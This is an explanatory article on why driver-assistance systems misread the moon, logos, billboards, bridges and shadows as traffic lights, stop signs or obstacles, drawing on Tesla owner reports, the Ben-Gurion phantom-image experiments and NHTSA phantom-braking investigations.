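Reasonable engineering choices can lead to this result. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) describes the traffic light system of a self-driving car built at the University of Toronto for a student competition. A trained network finds lights in the camera images, and the software matches them to a map of signal positions. If a light is not on the map, the software works out its distance from the standard size of a traffic light. Once the light has appeared in two frames in a row, the software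 starts a track for it and keeps the stored position from then on, because traffic lights do not move.

The two-frame rule works only if false positives rarely persist in one place, but the moon stays in the same part of the image for minutes. Such a system could therefore accept the moon as an unmapped light and give it a position on the road. Wu and colleagues do not report any test with the moon, and Tesla's software may work differently.

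### Distance from an assumed size

Some Tesla owners came to suspect that their cars also judged distance by size. The stop signs involved were unusually large but real, unlike the printed ones on billboards that have fooled Teslas. The Drive's *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* described an owner whose car stopped well short of the line, but only on certain exit ramps. The owner measured the signs there at just over 48 inches, compared with 30 inches in the owner's neighbourhood. Another owner, Omar Qazi, had noticed early stops on a San Francisco street with very large signs.

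The arithmetic fits. Suppose the software assumes that every stop sign is 30 inches wide. It then calculates the distance by dividing 30 inches by the angle that the sign spans. A 48-inch sign spans 1.6 times the expected angle, so the calculated distance is 30 ÷ 48, or 62.5 per cent, of the true one. The software would place a large sign 40 metres away at only 25 metres. (The first owner wondered whether a sign 60 per cent larger would seem 60 per cent closer. It would seem 37.5 per cent closer.)

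If the software kept recalculating the distance to the sign, the error would shrink as the car approached. With 8 metres to go, for example, it would calculate 5. Stopping far too early makes more sense if the software fixes the sign's position from a distance and then doesn't update it, as seems to have happened with the moon. In Qazi's video, the display placed the sign between two parked cars, several feet before the intersection, but the real sign was much closer to the crosswalk.

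All of this is inferred from what owners saw. Tesla has not confirmed that its software estimated distance from size, and The Drive also reported that other owners thought the software located signs from images over time and that size made no difference. Estimating distance from size would explain both the early stops and the moon error. If software assumes a standard size for traffic lights and labels the moon as one, it must place the moon close by, because the calculation cannot return the moon's actual distance of 384,000 kilometres.

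### What else could have ruled it out

Other ways of measuring distance could have exposed the error. Lidar would get a reflection from a signal 33 metres away and none from the moon. But Wu and colleagues point out that lidar's limited vertical field of view can miss overhead signals, that stereo cameras are unreliable when the target covers only a few pixels, and that single-camera depth estimates are poor in the region of the sky. They therefore used maps and standard sizes instead.

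A map of traffic lights is the most direct check. In *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, published by Google, Fairfield and Urmson (2011) showed how to map traffic lights in three dimensions so that a car can predict where each should appear. Waymo's maps record the exact location of traffic lights, according to its *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016). At Oxford, Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) observed that searching a whole image for lights increases the chance of false detections, and used a map to limit the search to the parts of the image where a light could be, allowing for errors in the map and in the car's position.

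A car that can detect that it is on a highway should require far stronger evidence before it accepts a traffic light, because signals are rare there. As an invented example, suppose a detector's reading is 10,000 times as likely when a signal is present as when there is none. At a place where a signal is as likely as not, that reading makes the odds 10,000 to 1 in favour of a real light. On a stretch of highway where only one location in a million has a signal, the same reading leaves the odds at about 100 to 1 against.

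But maps go out of date. Road crews put up temporary signals and move old ones, and a car that ignored every unmapped light would eventually drive through a real red one. Wu and colleagues therefore accept unmapped lights, which gives up some of the map's protection against false ones. A map also helps less at a junction that has signals. In the forum thread, a second owner was stopped at traffic lights in Seattle when the display added the sun as a third light that kept switching between yellow and red. It vanished when the car moved off. The owner guessed that the real lights on either side had made the software mistake the sun for another.

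Tesla's feature for traffic lights and stop signs uses the forward-facing cameras "in addition to GPS data", according to the section *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* in a 2026 edition of the Model S owner's manual. Up-to-date maps make the feature more accurate, but even the newest omit some lights and signs, so it "relies heavily" on what the cameras detect. The manual also warns that the feature may wrongly detect a traffic light or stop sign and slow the car unexpectedly. The software in Nelson's car may have used maps differently from the way this edition describes.

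The same edition gives a possible reason why Nelson's car barely slowed. The display can show a light as faded, such as one for another lane, and the car does not slow for faded lights. Distance may also have mattered. At 64 miles an hour, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 58 metres to stop. If the software placed the yellow light 33 metres ahead, the car was too close to stop, and continuing was the correct response to a light that had just turned yellow. Without a log, there is no way to tell whether either explanation applies.

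Other clues could have helped distinguish the moon from a traffic light. A real signal hangs from a pole, a wire or a gantry, usually in a dark housing with other lamps, and it stands at a junction or crossing with a place to stop. A steady yellow light also turns red after a few seconds. Wu and colleagues built the legal order of the colours into their software, which uses it to correct unlikely readings. That kind of check works only if the software keeps tracking the same light. If it registers a new light every few seconds, none stays yellow long enough to be flagged. Software could also calculate the moon's position in the sky from the time and the car's location, and flag any round light in that direction as possibly the moon.

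Loosening the detector and relying on later checks can still be a sound design. *Zeus* (2020), the account of a car that twice won a student self-driving competition, describes an intersection where the car would not proceed on green. A noise-reduction setting had made the software miss one of the lights, and the software assumed that the missing light was red. The paper recommends accepting more false positives and then filtering them out with tracking and knowledge of the scene. Business Insider similarly wrote of Tesla that recognising too many lights is arguably safer than recognising too few.

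On that view, the trained detector in Nelson's car made an understandable mistake when it labeled the moon a traffic light, because the camera had accurately shown a yellow disc. The more serious failure came afterwards, when the software gave the disc a position on the road and nothing removed it. It is not public whether engineers wrote those later steps by hand or a network learned them.

### Tesla's response and later software

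Tesla does not appear to have publicly explained the error. SlashGear found no response from the company or from Musk when the clip appeared. More than two weeks later, Axios' *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps* (2021) reported that Tesla had not publicly addressed the reasons. The Drive could not get a comment on the stop signs either, because Tesla had dissolved its public relations department.

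No reports from 2025 or 2026 have surfaced of current Tesla software mistaking the moon for a traffic light. That is weak evidence that Tesla fixed the problem, since a repeat of a familiar glitch is less likely to make the news. The 2021 clip is also a poor guide to how Teslas behave now, because it predates the company's end-to-end network. In the closest later report, InsideEVs' *All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better* relays one owner's account of Full Self-Driving misreading a real yellow signal when sunlight struck it directly.

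The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation into phantom braking by Teslas in June 2026. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), records a steep fall in incidents but does not mention the moon or false traffic lights. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into the more dangerous error of missing a real signal. The agency cited 18 complaints and one media report of cars using Full Self-Driving that failed to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or failed to detect and display the signal's correct state. It also cited six crashes in which a car using the system had entered an intersection against a red light.

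## Pictures and logos read as stop signs

In 2020 and 2021, Tesla owners filmed their cars mistaking a restaurant sign, a flag and a billboard for stop signs or traffic lights. Measuring distance correctly would have been enough to rule out the moon as a traffic light, but it helps much less with these objects because they stand beside the road, about as far away as real signs.

### A burger logo, a flag and a billboard

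Tesla began releasing its feature for traffic lights and stop signs in April 2020. Soon afterwards, an owner posted a video of a car mistaking a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. Business Insider reported that the car began to slow down on a 40-mph road and then carried on.

An advertisement made the error famous. Burger King released a commercial on 23 June 2020 that used part of the owner's video and offered a free burger to "smart car" owners who posted a photo at a restaurant, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Autopilot confused a Burger King sign for a stop sign*. Publicis Latvia, the agency behind the campaign, estimated in an awards entry published by Cannes Lions (2021) that the coverage generated at least 100 million impressions.

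Despite the publicity, there is little evidence of this error. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* found that several Tesla owners had posted pictures for the offer but none had reproduced the error. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) expressed doubt about whether to believe the campaign. However, the offer lasted only one day, so the lack of a second example is weak evidence against the error. Business Insider also reported that a later Tesla update solved the problem, which suggests that it was real.

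Colour and outline probably misled the detector, though Tesla has not published an explanation. Burger King's logo at the time had red lettering inside a rounded shape, and a stop sign is a red octagon with white lettering. The two look very different up close, but the car has to detect a stop sign from far away to brake in time. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour needs 80 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. In a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over 50 degrees, a 30-inch stop sign 100 metres away is only about 11 pixels wide, and its letters are about 4 pixels high. At that size, the image shows little more than a reddish blob on a pole. The letters become readable as the car gets closer, which would explain why the car in the video started to slow and then carried on.

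In October 2020, a Reddit user posted a video from a stationary Tesla Model 3 facing two tall flags that read "coop" in rounded red and orange letters. The car's display showed traffic lights, not a stop sign. Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, observed that the lights appeared when the flags were easier to read. Interesting Engineering's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (2020) attributed the lights to the round letters and described them changing from red to yellow and back as the flags moved.

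The video shows both the display and the flags, so it is good evidence that the system mislabelled the flags, but it can't show wrong braking because the car was standing still. The system seems to have relied on colour and roundness alone. Checking whether the lights grew in the view would have ruled out the moon, but it could not help here because the car was stationary and the flags really were nearby. A real signal does not go from red to yellow and back to red, however, so a rule about the order of colours could have rejected these lights, as long as the software tracked each one as the same object throughout.

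The billboard that Andy Weedman reported is the best documented of the three cases. In April 2021, Weedman wrote on Twitter that his Model 3 "kept slamming on the brakes" in an area with no stop sign, and that he noticed the billboard only after a few drives. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* identified it as an advertisement reminding drivers to stop for school buses. It showed an exact image of a stop sign next to an enormous police officer. Futurism reported that in a follow-up video the car slowed from 35 miles an hour to a full stop in the middle of the road with Autopilot on. There is no log of this case either, but the car made the error at the same spot on several drives, and Weedman filmed it again after working out the cause.

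### A sign and a picture of a sign

In the Burger King and Coop errors, the software mislabeled a logo as a stop sign and some letters as traffic lights. Developers can correct mistakes like these by training the detector on more pictures, although correcting the error for one logo may not prevent similar errors with others.

Weedman's car made a different mistake. It correctly recognised the stop sign pictured on the billboard, and Jalopnik was impressed that it could do so on an unlit panel. But the software then treated the picture as a real sign that the car had to obey.

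Philosophers similarly distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A police officer who shouts "Stop!" uses the word, while a teacher who explains how to spell "stop" only mentions it. The billboard's designers were mentioning a stop sign to tell drivers what to do when a school bus displays one.

A human driver can tell the printed stop sign from a real one in several ways. A real sign has its own edge and usually its own pole, whereas the printed one is on a much larger panel among other pictures. It may also be the wrong size. Stop signs normally stand close to the road at a junction, but this billboard stood beside a stretch of road with nothing to stop for. Finally, a driver can see that the picture is part of an advertisement, since the police officer in it is six metres tall.

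A detector that passes on only a box and a label discards most of this information, so later modules cannot distinguish a "stop sign" on a billboard from one on a pole. If Tesla's 2021 software worked this way, which is not publicly known, no later rule could have used the label to determine that the sign was on a billboard. The software needed an extra step to judge whether the sign applied to the car, and it either lacked that step or made the wrong judgment.

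A simple rule, such as obeying only stop signs on poles, would be dangerous. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a summary of a February 2020 talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, mentions stop signs that construction workers wave and others that hang off school buses. The school-bus signs, which were the subject of the billboard, gave Tesla good reason to train its cars to accept a stop sign attached to a large flat surface.

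### The Ben-Gurion experiments

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested whether two commercial driver assistance systems could tell real objects from images without depth, which they called phantoms. They tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware, and the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera and display that warns the driver but does not control the car.

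Both products treated the images as real. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road, slowing from 18 miles an hour to 14. It also stopped in the middle of a campus road for a stop sign that appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a television-sized screen. The Mobileye device gave false notifications about projected road signs.

An image that lasted 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye device, according to *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a WIRED article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University. A camera running at 36 frames a second takes about 15 pictures in 0.42 seconds, so a filter that drops only detections lasting one or two frames would let such an image through.

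The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but a projected pedestrian has no body for the radar or ultrasonic sensors to detect. In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues concluded that the car gave priority to the camera when the sensors disagreed. If so, both the sensor fusion and the trained detector failed. Radar can't expose a false stop sign in the same way, because a metal sign and a screen both return an echo, and neither echo shows what is written there.

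Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over at any time. Such a driver could override the braking, but might not notice the image that caused it.

In a later study, *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) tested which cues the Mobileye 630 PRO used to recognise road signs. The device accepted projected signs in colours that real signs never have, as well as signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. The researchers concluded that it relied on shape and ignored colour and surroundings. It also read a number on a printed lottery advertisement as a 50 km/h speed limit. The researchers had altered another number on that advertisement, but not this one, so the same error could occur without an attacker. Colour may well have misled the Teslas that reacted to Burger King and Coop signs, but it cannot explain the errors of a device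 that ignored colour.

The 2020 study also proposed a check called GhostBusters, which examines each sign after the camera's detector has found it. Four small neural networks each process a different aspect of the image:

- the light coming from the sign;
- the sign's surface, which might show the texture of bricks or leaves;
- the context, meaning the scene around the sign with the sign itself removed;
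- depth, which the network estimates from movement between frames.

A final network combines the four results. In the researchers' test it caught 99.4 per cent of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6 per cent.

That result is strong, but it applies to projections. The team filmed real signs on city streets at night, and filmed phantoms by driving past images projected onto nine surfaces. A projection glows and picks up the texture of the surface behind it. A printed billboard in daylight does neither, so the context network would probably have mattered most in Weedman's case. Depth would have helped less, because a real road sign is flat too.

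The system may also reject some real signs even though it rejected none in the test. If an error never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 per cent confidence. The test set contained 5,108 images, so even if every one had shown a real sign, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes ten stop signs a day might ignore one about every six months. Running a real stop sign is usually more dangerous than stopping for a false one.

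### What each fix would cost

Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that the attacks would not have worked on cars with lidar, because lidar measures distance and does not register the image on a billboard. His argument is convincing for the projected pedestrian, since the laser pulses would have hit only flat road, but less so for signs. Lidar detects a solid surface whether a stop sign is real or pictured on a billboard, and the instruction to stop is in the markings on that surface.

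Lidar can still help by measuring the size of the sheet and finding its edges. The reflection's strength is another clue, because real signs have a coating that sends light back towards its source. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses weak lidar reflections to correct cases where its software mistakes the back of a sign for the front. Weak reflections might also help identify an ordinary printed billboard, but they would be a less reliable clue for a dirty or faded sign.

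A printed stop sign has also stopped Waymo's robotaxis, which carry lidar. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records a demonstration by Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona and stood beside the road wearing a shirt with a stop sign on it. Some viewers objected that the first car might have stopped because Carr seemed about to step into traffic. He repeated the test from the pavement, and the cars stopped in three of four further attempts, according to Mulach's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*. Carscoops reported that the cars were less consistent at night, perhaps because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

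Carr suspected that the software had mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. If so, stopping was sensible. Depth measurements could not have distinguished him from a worker, because a worker holding a sign also has a stop sign in front of their body.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm everything the camera detects is also risky. Ben Nassi, the lead researcher at Ben-Gurion, told WIRED that a system that ignores unconfirmed objects will "probably have some accidents". Miller replied that cars with lidar had solved this problem. The T-shirt test shows that lidar alone is not enough to determine which signs a car should obey, but it does not refute Miller's claim about obstacles.

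Jalopnik warned that a car trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might also ignore a real one in front of a billboard. A moving camera can distinguish the two because only the real sign shifts against the billboard as the car approaches. For example, a 30-inch sign might stand 50 metres ahead of the car and 5 metres to the side, with a billboard 10 metres behind the sign. After the car has driven 20 metres, the sign will have shifted against the billboard by about 0.9 degrees, or roughly two-thirds of the sign's apparent width.

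Waiting for this evidence uses up braking distance. At 35 miles an hour, the car covers the 20 metres in 1.3 seconds. That leaves 30 metres to stop, so it must brake at about 4 metres per second squared instead of 2.4. It could slow gently while it gathers the evidence, but it would also slow a little for every misleading billboard.

A map of stop signs would probably have prevented the error in Weedman's case, because there was no stop sign there. Like a map of traffic lights, though, it would not show a temporary sign that a road crew put up this morning. Electrek also quoted Karpathy's objection that the industry should not assume detailed lidar maps would be available for these features worldwide.

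Nassi, Shams and colleagues suggested a shared database that drivers' cars keep up to date. This would shorten the delay, but it needs a constant connection, and false reports or fake GPS signals could corrupt it. They also suggested putting a machine-readable code on every legitimate sign, an idea Jalopnik had raised too. Cars would ignore signs without the code, which would be safe only after the authorities had added it to every sign, including those workers carry.

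Memory of earlier drives could also have helped. Weedman worked out the problem after a few trips, while the car kept braking. Software could record that the driver overrode the stop each time, then require stronger evidence of a stop sign at that location. But some drivers roll through real stop signs, and learning from them would make the software less likely to stop where it should. The authorities might also install a real sign near the billboard later. And the car would still stop the first time it passed the billboard.

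A false detection can last longer when a car keeps signs in memory during a drive. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past its location. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory and cleared a stop sign only after passing its location.

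This design helps when a lorry briefly hides a real sign, but it also means a single false detection can be enough. If the software had ten independent chances to accept a false sign, each with a 5 per cent probability, the probability of accepting it at least once would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Successive detections are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but because the software remembers the sign, later and better views can't correct the mistake.

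### Evidence from newer cars

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown a printed or displayed stop sign to the latest Tesla or Waymo software, and the results from 2020 may not apply to it. Wang and colleagues also tried stickers that earlier researchers had designed to hide real signs from detectors. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. Their average success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent in the original papers. These stickers cause missed signs rather than false ones, but the gap suggests that a trick that works on one system may not work on others.

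In early 2025, video maker Kyle Paul drove two Teslas using Full Self-Driving towards a wall painted to look like open road. According to CBT News' *YouTuber tests Tesla's FSD system, raises questions about detection capabilities*, the Model Y failed to detect the wall, but the Cybertruck stopped. The cars had different hardware and software, so the test cannot show which difference mattered, but it does show that one version of Full Self-Driving could still mistake a picture for the thing it depicted.

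*Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, November 2026) reports on a study in which Full Self-Driving misidentified road signs. This is a labelling error, like the Burger King case, and is weak evidence about how the software would respond to a correctly recognised picture of a sign.

Working out which instructions apply is still hard even when every sign is real. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that on 20 November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. At such an intersection, a police officer may wave a car past a stop sign that the software has labelled correctly and that would normally apply.

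## Braking for overpasses and shadows

Some cars brake hard as they approach a motorway bridge, even though the lane beneath it is empty. Others brake for a shadow on a sunny road. Both errors are phantom braking, and a driver cannot easily tell them apart, but they start in different sensors. Radar can cause a car to brake for a bridge even when it has measured the bridge's distance and speed accurately. Shade does not change how tarmac reflects radio waves, so braking for a shadow starts with the cameras.

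### Why radar puts a bridge in the lane

Suppose a car is approaching a bridge 150 metres away. The car's radar is half a metre above the road and the underside of the bridge is 5 metres above the road, so the bridge is 4.5 metres higher than the radar, which at that distance is an angle of 1.7 degrees. The middle of a lorry's tail, about 2 metres above the road, would be at 0.6 degrees from the same distance. To tell the bridge from a lorry, the radar must separate echoes about one degree apart vertically, which a radar with a single horizontal row of antennas cannot do.

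The angle grows as the car approaches, but too late to help much. At 60 metres, roughly the car's stopping distance when braking at 7 metres per second squared, the angle is still only 4.3 degrees.

Closing speed doesn't distinguish the bridge from a stopped lorry either. The bridge is slightly above the radar, so its measured closing speed is lower than the lorry's, but only by about one centimetre a second.

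NVIDIA's *Perceiving with Confidence*, a post about its driving software, describes the traditional way to interpret radar. A strong, dense cluster of echoes is likely to be a large object, and if the cluster also moves, it is probably a car. A bridge and a stopped lorry both produce strong clusters that do not move.

Engineers therefore have to decide how much weight to give a stationary echo. Suppose a car passes under a bridge or sign gantry every two miles of motorway and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once in 10,000 miles. It would get 5,000 harmless echoes for every dangerous one. A car that braked for all of them would be undriveable, so makers have good reason to discount stationary echoes unless another sensor confirms them. But the car may then also discount the echo from a truck across the road.

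A radar that measures height would help a great deal on flat roads, but less where the road dips to pass under a bridge. If the road drops 4.5 metres over those 150 metres, a gradient of 3 per cent, the underside of the bridge is level with the radar of a car that has not yet started down the slope. Even a perfect height measurement would place the bridge straight ahead, and the software would need data on the shape of the road to work out that the car will pass beneath it.

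### Tesla's list of harmless places

Tesla ran into this problem when it tried to expand the role of radar, which its cars had used only to supplement the camera. In *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), the company announced that radar would become able to trigger braking without the camera's confirmation, and acknowledged the risk of false alarms. Metal reflects radar like a mirror, and a dished metal surface amplifies the echo, so a discarded drink can with its concave end facing the car can appear to be a large obstacle. Wood and painted plastic are almost transparent to radar.

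Tesla's first two remedies were to extract more detail from each radar reading and to compare readings taken a tenth of a second apart, which helps to reject spurious reflections. Neither is enough for a bridge, because its echo is real and steady. Tesla said the hardest cases were overhead signs on a rise and bridges over a dip, because the car often seems to be on a collision course with them. Satellite positioning and map data did not give height accurately enough to show whether the car would pass underneath, and by the time the car reached the change in slope it would be too late to brake.

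Tesla used its customers' cars to build a "whitelist" of stationary objects that were safe to drive past. Each car would record the position of signs, bridges and other such objects, and compare when it would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla added its location to the list. At first, as Fortune (2016) also reported, the cars would only gather data. Once the data suggested that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly on radar alone, and the force would rise to full strength when a collision was about 99.99 per cent certain.

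If that estimate of certainty were accurate, at most one full-force stop in 10,000 would be false, but Tesla did not publish figures showing that it was accurate.

The list is a sensible way to compensate for a sensor that cannot measure height, but it has gaps. A new bridge is missing from it until enough Teslas have driven underneath. A lorry that breaks down beneath a listed bridge is a more serious problem, because its echo comes from almost the same distance and direction as the bridge's. Tesla did not explain how the software would distinguish the two. If it ignored strong echoes at that location, it would avoid false alarms from the bridge but could also miss the lorry.

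### Why Tesla removed radar

Five years later, Tesla's cars were still slowing for bridges. In June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, who led the company's AI work, explained at a computer vision conference why new Teslas no longer had radar. *Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on the talk, records a "bridge false slowdown" that had been very common in the older software. Yoney (2021), in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru*, attributed false readings to radar's poor vertical resolution, but also blamed an overpass's shadow. Radar does not register shadows, so the overpass itself must have been the cause.

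The older software combined radar with cameras, so the bridge's echo was probably only part of the problem. In *Elon tweets "pure vision" will solve phantom braking*, a thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum, one owner pointed out that such a system still has to match each radar echo to something in the camera image. If the software matched the bridge's echo to a car driving towards the bridge, it would conclude that the car had stopped in the lane. This is a conjecture about Tesla's system, but it would explain how a slowdown could happen even though the camera correctly showed moving traffic. The error would then come from the step that combines radar and camera data, not from the trained network.

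Karpathy also complained, according to the notes, that a manhole cover could return a stronger radar signal than the car in front and falsely trigger emergency braking. When the car in front braked very hard, the radar tracker lost it and picked it up again several times. Radar also performed badly at low speeds, because a stopped car has the same speed as everything around it. NVIDIA engineers likewise say that speed does not help separate objects when the car and its surroundings are all still.

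The most impressive comparison involved a stationary vehicle ahead. The older software detected it at 110 metres, while the new camera-only network first reacted at 180. Owners in the forum thread who studied the slide thought that the camera's detection flickered at first and became steady at about 145 metres. Even detection at 145 metres allows gentler braking, because a car travelling at 65 miles an hour has to brake at 3.8 metres per second squared to stop in 110 metres, but only at 2.9 to stop in 145.

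None of this measured how often the new network would brake for nothing. The notes on the talk list a crash rate of one in 5 million miles for the older software but no rate yet for the new software. The new software had driven 15 million miles, 1.7 million of them on Autopilot. At the old rate, 1.7 million miles would produce about a third of a crash, so it was too early for a comparison. Crash counts also leave out phantom braking that doesn't cause a collision.

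Karpathy justified the decision with a tweet by Elon Musk, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*: "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He argued that vision was becoming about 100 times better, so radar had started to contribute noise. That conclusion doesn't follow from the quality of the two sensors alone, because a worse sensor is still useful if it makes its mistakes at different times from the better one and the software can tell when to trust it. Radar is unreliable around bridges but fairly good at telling shadows from cars, since only the car returns an echo.

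Tesla continued to use radar to prepare training data. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), the company labelled a million ten-second videos with the help of radar. It also developed more than 200 "triggers" that flagged possible mistakes, including disagreements between camera and radar. The new network then ran silently in customers' cars, and Tesla compared its output with the older network's output, the radar readings and the driver's behaviour.

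A better argument for Tesla's choice is that combining radar and camera data well takes work. Karpathy conceded that engineers could have tuned the radar tracker to stop it dropping objects, but he thought their time was better spent elsewhere. Some owners in the thread objected that the camera's output flickered too, and that Tesla was willing to work on that. Karpathy's talk did not show that a well-built combination of radar and cameras would do worse than cameras alone.

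Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar in North America in May 2021, according to a company statement reproduced by Gizmodo Australia. The first of these cars had no working automatic emergency braking or forward collision warning. Yoney understood that the company would restore both within weeks. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that version 9 of Full Self-Driving also stopped using radar. Tesla also began switching off the radar in cars already on the road.

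Some Tesla engineers had warned against removing radar. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarizes a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts, who described more crashes, near misses and other mistakes after the change. The article supports the claim that removing radar caused problems, but the former employees spoke anonymously and it gives no rates, so it can't show how large the problems were. It also reports that by 2023 Tesla was fitting a new high-resolution radar to cars with its latest computer.

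### Honda's system with both sensors

Phantom braking in a car with both radar and a camera would show that relying on one sensor is not the only cause. Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System, which uses both, is an emergency system that brakes when it predicts a collision, whether or not the driver is using cruise control.

NHTSA opened an investigation of the system in February 2022, five days after it opened its investigation of Tesla. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Investigates 1.7 Million Hondas for Random Braking* (2022) reported an initial 278 complaints. In April 2024 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall, and widened it to about 3 million Accord and CR-V cars. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. NHTSA had received 1,294 of the complaints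 directly, and 31 of those alleged a crash. The larger figures appear to include reports from Honda, with duplicates removed.

A second engineering analysis followed in January 2025. According to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it covers about 295,000 Insight and Passport cars and 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. Honda said in both cases that some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. But many owners told the agency that a dealer could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal operation. Those replies are hard to reconcile with Honda's explanation, because an owner who reports that the car brakes with nothing in its path has not misunderstood the system if the dealer considers that normal.

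Neither analysis appears to have led to a recall or a published finding on the cause, and it is unclear whether both are still open. Owners have continued to complain. In March 2026 the driver of a 2021 Accord reported sudden braking at two places in the same town, each under a bridge that casts a dark shadow on the road. A following car nearly hit the Accord at one of the bridges, according to the complaint, which vindecoder.site reproduces as *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026).

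The driver blamed the shadow, which could have misled the car's camera, but the bridge could also have misled its radar. Driving under the same bridges on an overcast day or after dark would help to show which was responsible. If the car still braked, the bridge's radar echo would be the more likely cause, and if it braked only in sunshine, the camera would be. A log of each sensor's output would settle the question more safely.

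### How a camera might mistake a shadow for an obstacle

In a single image, a shadow on a road can look much like a low, dark obstacle because both can appear as dark patches with sharp edges. Suppose a bridge 25 metres wide casts a shadow that begins 50 metres ahead of a car whose camera is 1.4 metres above the road. In the image, the shadow would fill the same thin band as a barrier 47 centimetres high standing 50 metres away. Both would be about 14 pixels tall with a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over 50 degrees.

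The car's movement helps distinguish the barrier from the shadow. After another 20 metres, which takes 0.7 seconds at 65 miles an hour, the barrier would be about 23 pixels tall and the shadow about 31, because the shadow lies flat and its image grows faster as the car approaches. A network that takes in several frames can use this difference to reject the shadow, if it has been trained to do so. As with the billboard, though, waiting for that evidence uses up braking distance.

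This calculation shows how the confusion is possible, but not that Tesla's network made it. In The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022), Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said more generally that phantom braking happens when developers set the detection threshold badly. He added that other companies check one type of sensor against another, and that certainty is harder to reach with only one type.

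Radar would be a useful check on a shadow, but only if the design lets it override the camera. With older radars, engineers may have programmed the software to discount stationary echoes because of bridges. A missing echo is then weak evidence that the camera has detected only a shadow, since a stopped car would not give a usable echo either. The remedy for overpass braking therefore makes radar less useful against shadow braking.

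### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking by Teslas on 16 February 2022. It covered Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, about 416,000 cars at the time. NHTSA had received 354 complaints in nine months from owners whose cars braked at highway speed while using cruise control or other assistance features. The owners described the braking as random and often repeated within a single drive. The NHTSA document opening the investigation does not mention shadows.

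Other triggers were prominent in the early complaints. The Washington Post found that owners often blamed oncoming trucks on two-lane roads. One owner said the car slowed from 50 miles an hour almost to a standstill, apparently because of a large truck in the opposite lane. *NHTSA Complaint #11450616*, one of those the agency listed when it opened the case, describes the same trigger and reports that the braking was easy to reproduce several times a day. In another case, a plastic bag set off the brakes. Trucks and bags are real objects, so the software may have detected them correctly but misjudged their path or importance.

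The case covered 695,000 cars when NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026. The agency had received 1,182 complaints directly and obtained 25,731 reports from Tesla. After removing duplicates, it counted 25,900, or roughly one for every 27 cars, though some owners may have reported more than once. Tesla had received nearly 22 times as many reports as the agency, so the public complaints greatly understate how many owners noticed the problem.

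NHTSA described a typical event as a loss of 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds. Those ranges imply braking of between 1.5 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle, and 8.9, which is close to the hardest stop a car can make. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane that would explain the braking. Many described sunny conditions and shadows on fast roads. They typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes.

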